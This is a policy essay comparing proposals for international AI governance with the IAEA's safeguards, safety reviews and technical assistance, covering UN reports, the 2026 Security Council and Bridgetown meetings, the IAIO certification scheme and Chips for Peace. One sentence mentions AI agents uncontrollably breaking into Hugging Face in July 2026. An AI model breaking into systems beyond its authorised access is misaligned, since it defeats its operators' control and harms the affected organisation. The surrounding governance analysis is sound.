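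When a reporter asked the Secretary-General to expand, he replied that only member states could create such an agency, according to the UN transcript *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He said the IAEA had the advantage of being a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He did not say what powers the new agency should have. "Knowledge-based" fits the IAEA's research, standards and training. The regulatory functions could be safeguards, or the safety conditions that the IAEA attaches to its own projects.

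His other answers that day suggest he had safety in mind. He doubted that anyone could write lasting rules for such a fast-moving technology, and preferred codes of conduct and other "soft law" that governments, companies and scientists would keep revising. He wanted binding law only for a few red lines, such as a ban on autonomous weapons. Inspectors need fixed rules to check against, and he expected most rules to go out of date quickly, so he was probably not asking for an inspectorate. When another reporter brought up OpenAI's proposal, he said it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean" by regulation.

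The Reuters story about the briefing, published by MalaysiaNow as *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023), began by reporting that Guterres had backed a proposal by AI executives for a "watchdog". A line under the headline listed the powers OpenAI had proposed for such a body: restricting deployment, vetting compliance with safety standards and tracking computing power. Guterres had asked for none of these powers, but readers could easily have concluded that he wanted all three.

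### The advisory body's report of 2024

In October 2023 the UN formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity. Their terms of reference included considering a new international agency. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend one for the time being. Members had learned from their consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

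The members made seven milder recommendations. A scientific panel would report on AI's capabilities and risks. Governments would meet twice a year to compare policies and could voluntarily report serious incidents to each other. For safety, a standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and tests. Assistance would come from a network of training centres and a global fund, which might, for example, help pay for small models that advise farmers in their own language. The last two recommendations were common principles for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of the seven required governments to let inspectors into data centres. The IAEA's Statute made help with a reactor project conditional on inspections, but the members set no such condition for help from the fund.

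They discussed the IAEA at some length and saw at its heart a "grand bargain", in which states shared the benefits of nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees against further weapons. This is a fair summary of the project agreements of 1956. It fits the present system less well, because a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must accept safeguards whether or not it receives help from the Agency.

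The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence explained why the comparison with nuclear energy is limited. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of the infrastructure, whereas the most powerful AI is spread across industry and governments. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the body's members expected AI weapons to be neither. These are objections to copying safeguards, but the members did see a model in safety and security. They suggested that governments might share news of AI incidents, much as they use the IAEA for "mutual reassurance".

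The members did not rule out a stronger agency later. They named three developments that might justify one: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. They also warned that AI moves so fast that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late. A government could argue that the first of these developments came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

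The members sketched an agency whose functions would include setting safety standards, monitoring AI systems that could threaten peace or cause grave breaches of human rights, investigating reports of misuse, verifying that states comply with international obligations, and coordinating the response to emergencies. Standards and emergency response belong to safety, and verifying compliance resembles safeguards. The IAEA does nothing comparable to monitoring for human rights abuses. The members drew on the experience of several bodies and treaties, including the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has inspectors, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The proposal comes close to bundling because it lists the functions separately, but it does not set out the terms on which states would accept each one.

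Governments have since acted on the milder recommendations. The General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel in 2025, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026. Khaleej Times' *World must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future, warns UN chief* (2026) reports that Guterres asked there for jointly agreed standards and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", and said he would urge the General Assembly to create the fund. Verifying a risk means finding out whether a model is dangerous, whereas IAEA inspectors verify whether a state has kept a promise.

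### Accascina's evaluation unit

The Geneva meetings prompted Gabriel Accascina, a former director at the UN Development Programme, to write an article for the news site PassBlue in July 2026. He complains that the UN deals only with the "demand side" of AI, meaning its effects on the people who use it or live with it, and has no presence on the "supply side", where companies build, test and release frontier models. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, evaluate a training run or collect reports of incidents across borders.

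Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test such models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina asks why the other 191 UN member states should go without the assurance that these tests give. He also gives an example of what happens when one government decides who can use a model. The US government used an export-control order to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later allowed its release to about a hundred institutions, all American.

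He writes that IAEA safeguards give the agency a standing technical presence in countries that have signed the NPT. Its staff work inside the facilities, which gives people in countries without nuclear programmes an assurance that their own governments could never have provided. Citing this precedent, he proposes a small evaluation unit within the UN, built from resources the organisation already has, such as its International Computing Centre. The UN would invite the AI laboratories to extend their existing voluntary agreements in London and Washington to this unit.

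The precedent and the proposal differ on almost every point that matters to the inspected party.

| Question | IAEA safeguards in a non-nuclear-weapon state | Accascina's evaluation unit |
|---|---|---|
| What do outsiders check? | Whether nuclear material remains in peaceful use | What a model can do before its release |
| Who triggers the check? | The IAEA, under the state's agreement | The laboratory, by submitting a model |
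| Can the inspected party refuse? | It cannot lawfully refuse a routine inspection, but the state may leave the NPT | Yes |
| Who sees the result? | The IAEA and the state; the Board and the public see broad conclusions | Accascina does not specify |
| What is the penalty? | A report to the Board, and perhaps to the Security Council | None, apart from losing the credential |
| What does the inspected party receive? | The assurance that others accept the same check | A credential to show to markets and governments |

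The right-hand column describes an invited review. The closest IAEA equivalent is the Operational Safety Review Team. Its missions would have been a better precedent for Accascina because they show that hosts do invite outsiders into sensitive plants. He says openly that his scheme is voluntary, so the conflation is mild, but the comparison with safeguards makes the assurance sound stronger than a voluntary test can provide.

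If four companies were about to release frontier models and only three submitted theirs to the UN unit, the other 191 states would learn something about three models and nothing about the fourth, which might be the one they should worry about. A comprehensive safeguards agreement avoids this gap in principle, because the state places all its nuclear material under verification. To reassure governments, the unit would also have to tell them what it found, but a company that expects the findings to be published has a reason to show the unit less.

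Accascina's main argument for expecting companies to cooperate is self-interest. They already cite the British and American tests as evidence of responsible development, and a UN test would give them similar evidence for customers elsewhere and spare them separate deals with individual countries. This is plausible, but a company's consent may not be enough. If the US government can take a model offline with an export-control order, as in his example, it could presumably also forbid the company to give that model to UN testers. The unit would also need the host government's permission, or at least its tolerance.

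He concedes that neither the United States nor China shows much willingness to open its laboratories. In his view the same was true of Washington and Moscow in 1953, but they had an agency four years later because both had concluded that "mutual visibility was preferable to mutual opacity". The history only partly supports him. The rivals founded the IAEA together, but it did not make them visible to each other, and their own voluntary agreements to accept some inspections took effect only in the 1980s. This history suggests that Washington and Beijing might set up an AI agency for other countries well before they let it into their own laboratories.

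The proposal has an advantage as a first step because it needs no treaty and little money. But a centre that runs computer services for UN bodies may not have the staff to test a frontier model.

### Grossi and the other candidates

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, is sceptical of an "IAEA for AI". On 7 July 2026 he told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said it was almost impossible to take in what was happening with algorithms in Russia, China and the United States, let alone to combine it all and pretend to be managing it. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria, and said it was also very important to work with the leading companies, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, to have "certain minimum guarantees". The headline of RIA Novosti's article,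 *Гендиректор МАГАТЭ Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), describes him as "against global control" of AI, which is a little stronger than the words the article quotes.

Rosatom, the company used in the comparison, is based in Russia, a nuclear-weapon state with no duty under the NPT to accept safeguards at home. Much of the Agency's work with such a company therefore has to rest on cooperation. Grossi did not explain what the minimum guarantees for AI would be or who would check them. If companies give these guarantees voluntarily, under common criteria, the guarantees belong to the safety function.

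Grossi, by then also a candidate to succeed Guterres, discussed the idea of an "IAEA for AI" at a debate on 23 July. According to Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*, he thought such an agency would be hard to set up because model development is so diffuse. He wanted a "collaborative platform" on which participants would define rules of behaviour together. Diffuse development makes it hard to find and count things, so his objection is to safeguards in particular. The objection is weaker for the largest training runs, which need data centres that inspectors could find, as Brundage argues. In the same article, AbdulRasheed Hussain, a policy analyst in Nigeria, agrees that such platforms are useful but warns that the most powerful actors may ignore them if nothing is binding.

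Grossi's campaign for Secretary-General may have influenced his position. The Security Council recommends a candidate for the post, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto one. Calling for inspections of American and Chinese laboratories would therefore have put his candidacy at risk. Still, his doubts rest on a technical reason that other critics share.

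Another candidate, Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga had nominated, made a much stronger comparison. She called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to an AFP story of 16 September that appeared in English as Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version, reports that she warned that AI would make a third world war even more dangerous and said that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future. She thought getting started was not difficult because everyone now knew that AI was a problem.

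She proposed no agency or inspections. Her phrase "like nuclear weapons" could refer to the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids most others to have them, or to an arms control agreement between two rivals. Her emphasis on Washington and Beijing suggests the second. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main arms control treaties with each other and checked compliance themselves, so the IAEA would be the wrong model for what she seems to have had in mind.

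The day before, Olara Otunnu, a Ugandan candidate for secretary-general, had proposed a "special body" on AI. According to TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI*, it would oversee the UN's own work on AI, potentially draw up frameworks for safety and governance, and use the technology to help lift people out of poverty. These functions are mostly coordination and assistance. The proposal could be counted as an endorsement of "a UN body for AI", but it would not require companies to accept inspections.

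### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

A week later, on 23 September, the Security Council heard from AI executives, including Altman. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made more specific proposals than most politicians had. Hürriyet Daily News reports that he wanted an international ban on using AI to make biological weapons, shared standards for model tests, better evaluation and verification systems, and a way for countries to report serious safety incidents to each other.

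The proposed ban on AI-made weapons is a rule for states to agree on, like the promise in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons. States made that promise, and IAEA safeguards check whether they keep it, but the agency cannot enforce it. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids biological weapons, whatever tools are used to make them, but it has no inspectorate. The proposed ban would need one even more, because no material goes missing when someone asks a model for help with a pathogen. The evidence would be in the user's conversations with the model, so inspections would raise a privacy question that inspections of nuclear fuel do not.

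Two items on Amodei's list, common testing standards and incident reporting, belong to safety. The closest model for incident reporting is the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which obliges a state to give the warning itself. The remaining item, evaluation and verification, could count as either safety or safeguards. If companies submit their models and evaluators advise them, it is a safety review. If an outside body can insist on testing a model to see whether its maker has kept to the standards, it has a power of compulsion like that of safeguards, but over safety, which the IAEA reviews by invitation. The list contains no assistance.

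The governments' proposals were vaguer. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband argued that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. In Hürriyet Daily News' account, none of the three asked for international inspectors. Barrot's framework could include them, but it could equally consist of common rules that each country enforces at home. The emergency response mechanisms China wanted would serve a safety function that a state can support without revealing anything about its own models.

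Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body. He argued that governments should build up their own expertise and institutions and cooperate internationally by sharing best practices. Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement* that, the day before, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The American position was still compatible with some of what the IAEA does, because sharing best practices is part of the agency's safety work and a government can do it without admitting inspectors.

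Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, welcomed the speeches but wanted much stricter measures: licences for AI companies, criminal liability for their executives, a halt to the most dangerous research, and the exclusion of companies that do not comply. He asked each country to impose these measures itself. National governments can license and prosecute companies on their own territory without a UN vote.

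### The framework Guterres asked for in November

By the autumn Guterres himself was putting national measures first. On 16 September, according to Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, he called national action "essential" and global coordination "indispensable", and suggested that the countries most advanced in AI contact each other, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails.

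The UN Secretary-General made his most concrete request on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He said that within a year member states should develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management", "backed by independent and credible oversight". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he thought countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. By the close of the summit, the call was for member states to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

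"Oversight" is the term in this request closest to inspection, and it could mean anything from inspectors with a right of entry to a committee that reads national reports. The UN's own explanations suggest the weaker end of that range. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, described the framework as neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. It would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report, likewise describes the summit's aim as finding common principles and methods that states could adapt to their national systems. The basic requirements for independent oversight would then apply to each country's own overseers.

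This is a weak form of the safety function. It requires less of states than the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which is at least legally binding. Guterres did not ask for anything resembling safeguards.

The UN Secretary-General included assistance in his proposals. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted to strengthen countries' ability to test AI in local conditions, and pointed to a UN-supported network of 27 training and research centres and to his proposal for a fund. Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams, compared with six in low-income countries.

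The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy "because we acted to hold their makers to account". *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he also asked for common baselines for frontier models and for "the safeguards those risks demand", evidently meaning protective measures in general. In nuclear energy, national regulators enforce such measures, since the IAEA cannot close an unsafe plant. He did want binding law on lethal autonomous weapons, as he had in 2023. He repeated his call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, having restated at Bridgetown his support for a ban.

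French President Emmanuel Macron made the only suggestion at Bridgetown that carried a penalty. In a video message, he argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of AI companies had signed the call. A country could impose this condition without the consent of the American or Chinese government, because it decides for itself what companies may sell on its territory. But the condition would give it no control over a model that a company keeps for its own use, and agreeing to the principles does not prove that a company follows them.

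### Support for an agency and consent to inspection

Many governments have made favourable statements about international bodies or common rules for AI. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017, and 32 states had signed a Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models. These statements and signatures do not show how many governments would admit inspectors.

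Legally, a state consents to each of the IAEA's functions separately, so it can accept help with safety without placing all its reactors under safeguards. Eight IAEA members have safeguards agreements that are not comprehensive: the five nuclear-weapon states, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. India invited an IAEA safety team to its Rajasthan power station in 2012 while keeping several other reactors outside safeguards.

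A government that supports an agency for AI might be willing to do some or all of four things: accept training and computing time from the agency, invite experts to review its own testing institute, report serious incidents, and admit inspectors to a data centre on a day the agency chooses. A government without an AI industry might well agree to all four, because inspections would hardly affect it. The United States, which sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown two months after opposing a global regulator, might agree to share some information about incidents but refuse inspectors.

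A country's refusal to take part matters more for inspection than for assistance. An agency could train officials in 150 countries without China's participation, but one that inspected frontier AI development everywhere except the United States and China would miss most of what it was set up to inspect. The number of supporters is therefore a reasonable measure for assistance but a poor one for inspection, which depends more on the consent of those two governments than on that of the other 191.

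Support for an agency with limited powers may lead to a stronger one. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence cites chemical weapons as an example, which states first restricted in the Hague Convention of 1899 but did not fully ban until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. IAEA safeguards expanded faster, from inspections of single projects to the Additional Protocol in about 40 years. But states had to agree to each extension, and some IAEA members have still not agreed to the later ones.

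## Proposals for shared safety standards and outside review

Governments find the IAEA's safety work easier to accept than its safeguards, and several researchers want to build on that work for AI. A proposal may borrow from the Agency's standards and the reviews it conducts at a government's invitation, or from the national regulators that license nuclear plants.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Those on domestic rules use bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models. One of their ideas is "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to demonstrate that certain risks stay below predetermined thresholds. A national regulator can insist on this because it can refuse a licence, whereas an IAEA review team could only recommend it.

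Among the works on international institutions that Hatz covers, five present the IAEA as a promising model, including Cha's (2024) article on lessons from its nuclear safety regulation. Hatz lists their proposed functions as promoting safe use, setting standards, doing technical research, helping states cooperate, and performing safeguards. A state could accept the first four without ever admitting an inspector it had not invited, but it could not accept safeguards on those terms. The IAEA's nuclear safety role gives it no authority to perform safeguards.

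An AI scheme in which countries invited reviews, as they do for nuclear safety, would be modest. If Brazil set up a regulator for frontier models and wanted to know how well it worked, it could invite foreign officials and engineers to review the regulator against a common standard. It would be free to ignore their recommendations.

Hatz cites Cha for two difficulties with the IAEA model. Both matter less for invited reviews than for an inspectorate, which has to find out what its host would rather hide. The first is that software spreads and changes quickly, so outsiders cannot easily monitor it. Invited reviewers do not have to search, because the host shows them its work. The second is that private companies dominate AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its early years. A national regulator can address this by requiring the companies on its territory to open their files.

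### A framework paper and its footnotes

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) credits the IAEA, in a passage on nuclear safety, with a mechanism "combining rigorous inspections with technical assistance". It also praises the Agency's regulatory systems and capacity building. Each of these phrases has a footnote to a treaty. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation for internet policy. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

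| Phrase in the paper | Treaty in the footnote | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| "Rigorous inspections" | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Compulsory safeguards on nuclear material in non-nuclear-weapon states |
| "Technical assistance" | 1986 convention on assistance after a nuclear accident | A framework for requesting and offering help in an emergency |
| "Authoritative regulatory systems" | 1986 convention on early notification | A duty to warn other states of an accident that could affect them |
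| "Capacity building" | Convention on Nuclear Safety | National reports, which the other parties review |

Of the four treaties, only the NPT provides for inspectors, and they count nuclear material. The other three concern safety, but none gives anyone the right to enter a plant. The passage therefore conflates safeguards with nuclear safety by attributing the rigour of safeguards to safety. The assistance is also narrower than technical cooperation, since the treaty in the footnote covers only help after an accident.

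This may just be loose drafting, in one paragraph of a survey that also covers climate, trade and public health. The authors choose better precedents for their own proposals. They recommend a UN platform for AI that would draw on the peer reviews of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which concern safety and place realistic demands on governments. They also suggest a common classification of AI risks, modelled on the international scale that grades nuclear events by severity, which governments can agree on without admitting inspectors.

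The paper's appendix repeats this confusion when it matches each proposal with a precedent. For monitoring and evaluating frontier models, it cites the IAEA's verification and the early notification convention. Neither involves an outsider judging how dangerous something is, which is the purpose of evaluating a model.

The appendix also proposes an emergency mechanism that would let countries jointly suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows. The precedent is the World Health Organization's emergency committee, whose advice leads to recommendations that governments can ignore. An agency that could halt a deployment would need far more authority than the committee has.

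The World Internet Conference's proposal relies mainly on reputation for ordinary compliance. The platform would continuously assess how well each country keeps its commitments and publish the results, and international conventions could later make some commitments legally binding. Publishing the results would put more pressure on a government than an IAEA safety mission, whose report may stay confidential. But a poor assessment works best on governments that care what others think, and it provides little information about a laboratory that nobody has visited.

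### The network of AI institutes

The framework paper faults joint assessments of frontier risks for including only a few countries. The main arrangement for such work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI models. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its mission statement (2024) described its members as "technical organisations". UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) does not include China among the ten members it lists: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

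The members dropped "safety" from the group's name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members have since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

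For their first joint test, in November 2024, members examined Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They did not need Meta to grant them access because it had already published the weights, but testers depend on the developer for access when a model's weights are private. In 2025 members tested AI agents for risks such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They were more interested in whether their testing methods worked than in how the models scored.

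The network has no enforcement powers. If its members found that a model gave useful help with a cyberattack, they could tell the developer and each other, but the network could not delay the release. One member could go further on its own, since the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, though only for models on the EU market.

The network's work is closest to the IAEA's drafting of safety standards. A stronger scheme would depend on this work, because if a Korean and a Canadian institute test the same model and get different results, neither can say with confidence that the developer has broken a common rule.

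### Certifying states instead of companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote a proposal that would put much more pressure on governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and ten others, 2023) proposes that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify states, not companies or models, for the way they regulate AI. Like comprehensive safeguards, the scheme makes an exception for the armed forces, by excluding AI that a state builds for military or intelligence purposes.

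The IAIO would first develop minimum standards with national regulators. Trager and colleagues suggest that these might require a certified state to license the development and deployment of any model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP. The state would also license companies that use large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centre operators would have to account for the chips they bought and refuse service to unlicensed developers.

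The two example thresholds fit together reasonably well. Take chips that perform 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that speed, as in the calculation for OpenAI's proposal. A data centre with 1,000 of them reaches the model threshold in

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. A developer who wanted to stay out of the regulator's sight would have to use a smaller site and wait longer, or split the work among several sites, a trick the authors foresee. The threshold itself has aged. It is about a three-hundredth of the compute in that earlier example, and the authors expected that regulators would have to adjust it as methods improved.

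Next, the IAIO would examine whether each state had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. The paper compares this with the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' controls on money laundering against eleven practical outcomes and puts countries with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list.

Member states would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states. If a company in an uncertified country trained a model and a manufacturer elsewhere used it to develop a washing machine, the manufacturer could not sell that machine in any member state. The manufacturer would probably switch to a model from a certified country, and the first company would lose a customer even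 though no foreign inspector had looked at its work.

In the strictest version, a state would have to adopt these trade bans before it could be certified. Trager and colleagues think this would avoid a common problem with international agreements, which is that each government would rather others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Every member's law would already contain the punishment, so a government that wanted to spare a friendly state would have to get the rules changed. But if a few large markets left, the whole arrangement could collapse, or at least weaken to the version in which the bans are optional.

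It is unclear how the import ban would work in practice. Customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a washing machine which model helped write its software. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. It also describes how the forestry industry certifies every link in the chain from forest to shop, because certified and uncertified planks look the same. A similar system for AI would need honest records from every company that handled the product.

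### Who would see the secrets

Foreign officials would see much less under this scheme than under OpenAI's 2023 proposal. The national regulator would oversee the laboratories, and the IAIO would review the regulator. The authors chose this arrangement partly because they feared that international inspectors with access to the most advanced companies would carry technical secrets abroad.

Setting standards could still reveal some secrets. If a company discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO ought to lower its threshold, but telling the IAIO why would alert competitors and foreign governments to the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest handling such information much as the IAEA handles intelligence from member states, with few readers and strict confidentiality, or letting a government recommend a standard without giving its reasons. They expect that governments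 will sometimes withhold the information anyway.

The IAIO would monitor companies directly only when a government asked it to. A small country with two AI companies might find this cheaper than setting up its own technical agency, and foreign customers might trust the result more. The proposal cites Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to a lift inspection company and said that a sign from the owner of the house would be less credible. Governments can decline this service, but companies cannot refuse it once their government has asked for it and can penalise them under its own laws.

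Trager and colleagues present the IAIO as an alternative to an "IAEA for AI", by which they mean an agency that inspects AI projects itself and refers violations to the Security Council. That contrast holds for the IAEA's safeguards but not for its safety function, because its Integrated Regulatory Review Service also examines the national regulator rather than the plant. Unlike that service, the IAIO would attach a penalty to a poor result.

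### The aviation precedent

The proposal explicitly borrows its penalty from aviation, shipping and finance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) ranks international monitoring in these fields as less intrusive than IAEA-style inspection, because monitors mainly examine how states regulate.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each state supervises its airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes how far the state complies with international standards, but it does not ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets those standards, and can keep airlines from countries that fail out of the United States. China and the EU have related rules. A government can also act alone in an emergency, as Britain did in 2015 when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt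 after a Russian airliner from there crashed.

The American assessment measures a country's ability to supervise its airlines, so an airline with a perfect record can lose its American routes because its government employs too few qualified inspectors. This is hard on the airline but gives it a strong reason to press its government for reform. A careful AI company in an uncertified country would be in the same position.

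Aviation audits also lead to assistance. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training there, and Britain, France and Singapore donated courses. This help continued until the country had resolved a significant safety concern. The IAIO would likewise help governments build up their regulators.

The aviation precedent is encouraging, but it has limits. A state controls the runways where aircraft land, but a model can reach users over the internet. Aviation regulators also bar aircraft that might crash. By contrast, the washing machine in the earlier example is probably harmless, and a member state would exclude it to put pressure on the government of the country where the model was trained. Finally, the great powers all want safe air travel, but Trager and colleagues admit that these powers' interests in AI diverge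 and that some might see the IAIO as a chance to learn about a rival's best companies.

### Consent when refusal is expensive

No state would have to apply for certification, and the authors note that the scheme does not need a treaty granting the IAIO special authority. States would therefore be legally freer to refuse than under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but how free they are in practice depends on the consequences of refusing.

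Suppose a country sells $50 billion of goods a year to member states, and a fifth of those goods rely on AI from its own companies. Staying outside puts $10 billion of exports at risk, at least until manufacturers switch to foreign models. If a competent regulator costs $100 million a year, the government will almost certainly apply, whatever it thinks of the standards. The import ban would barely affect a country that exports mainly coffee, though losing access to chips might matter to it. A country with a huge home market and its own chip industry could refuse and threaten to retaliate.

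The IAIO would also review safety, but governments might agree to its reviews for a different reason. Inviting an IAEA safety team is a sign that a government wants advice, while applying to the IAIO might only show that it wants to keep its customers. Some governments would pass the required laws and leave the regulator without staff, so the IAIO would have to check enforcement as well as statutes, even though officials would have a reason to hide weak spots. In their summary in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack openly write that states that fail are "excluded from valuable trade relationships" or suffer in some other way.

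Pressure of this kind can be legitimate. Every government decides what it lets into its market, and an importing country has a fair interest in how others supervise a technology that can harm its citizens. The objection is stronger when the states under pressure had no say in the standards. The World Internet Conference complains that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens while having little influence on decisions, and a scheme started by a few rich countries would invite the same complaint. The 2023 proposal would give states without frontier companies seats on the IAIO's board, offer them cheap monitoring and share safe AI technology with them. These measures would help, provided those states joined before the board settled the main standards.

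There is some evidence that trade pressure works. The authors cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. This may partly be because governments put trade provisions mainly into agreements they intend to keep.

Visits that began as a service on request could also become close to compulsory inspections. Trager and colleagues mention that members might trade in AI products and chips only with states that let the IAIO or a leading state monitor individual companies, though a government could still refuse. Trager and colleagues warn that such demands would be controversial because they extend one country's laws into another, and that they might make the certificate less attractive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*,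 proposes a narrower penalty, under which states without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

This pressure works best on countries that need the members' markets or chips more than the members need theirs. If the United States, which opposed a global regulator in September 2026, declined to be certified, the members would have to ban goods made with American models or abandon their own rule, and most would probably abandon it. The scheme could constrain a mid-level AI power fairly well, but for the two countries with most of the frontier companies, participation would remain about as voluntary as an IAEA safety review.

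## Chips for Peace and the exchange of technology for compliance

Trager and colleagues would enforce certification mainly by threatening states with lost trade. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, combines a similar threat with a promise of technology. O'Keefe modelled the title on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their hold on the chip supply chain to start an agreement that most other states could join. He says these countries contribute more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value.

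Members would make three commitments. They would require any frontier model developed or deployed on their territory to meet common standards for preventing global catastrophe. They would share the benefits of safe AI, and the countries that gained most from it would have to contribute. They would also try to prevent non-members from acquiring high-risk models, mainly through export controls on chips and possibly on cloud computing and model weights.

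If Kenya joined Chips for Peace, it would require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and would monitor the largest users of compute in its data centres. This would take little effort as long as Kenya had no frontier developer. In return, it might choose subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training, or cash. If it later let a developer ignore the standards, the other members could expel it, and it would lose access to frontier chips and models.

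For the most part, O'Keefe is open about combining the functions. He lists safety regulation, benefit sharing and nonproliferation as separate commitments and explains that they support each other, because the benefits compensate states for the burden of regulation and the export controls stop outsiders from undermining the other two. The nonproliferation commitment differs from IAEA safeguards because it denies technology to outsiders and involves no verification of members. He compares it to COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

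O'Keefe thinks states would not trust an international body to regulate their AI companies directly, so he prefers common standards that each state writes into its own law. To check compliance, he suggests inspections or evaluations by the central organisation's experts, "as in the IAEA". He does not say whether these would resemble safeguards inspections or invited safety reviews, so a government could not tell whether it could refuse one. He concedes that nobody yet knows whether monitoring is possible at an acceptable cost.

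"Chips for Peace" acknowledges that the scheme works best if private companies do most frontier development, because governments may be lenient with their own projects. It leaves open whether non-democracies could join. If China built an independent chip industry and stayed out of the scheme, the threat of expulsion would be much weaker, since an expelled member could buy Chinese chips.

### Scharre's version

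A year earlier, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had outlined a simpler exchange in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023). An international regime would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models, and monitor who is training very capable ones. Countries that accepted these controls would get easier access to such models for peaceful purposes such as scientific discovery, but not for making biological weapons.

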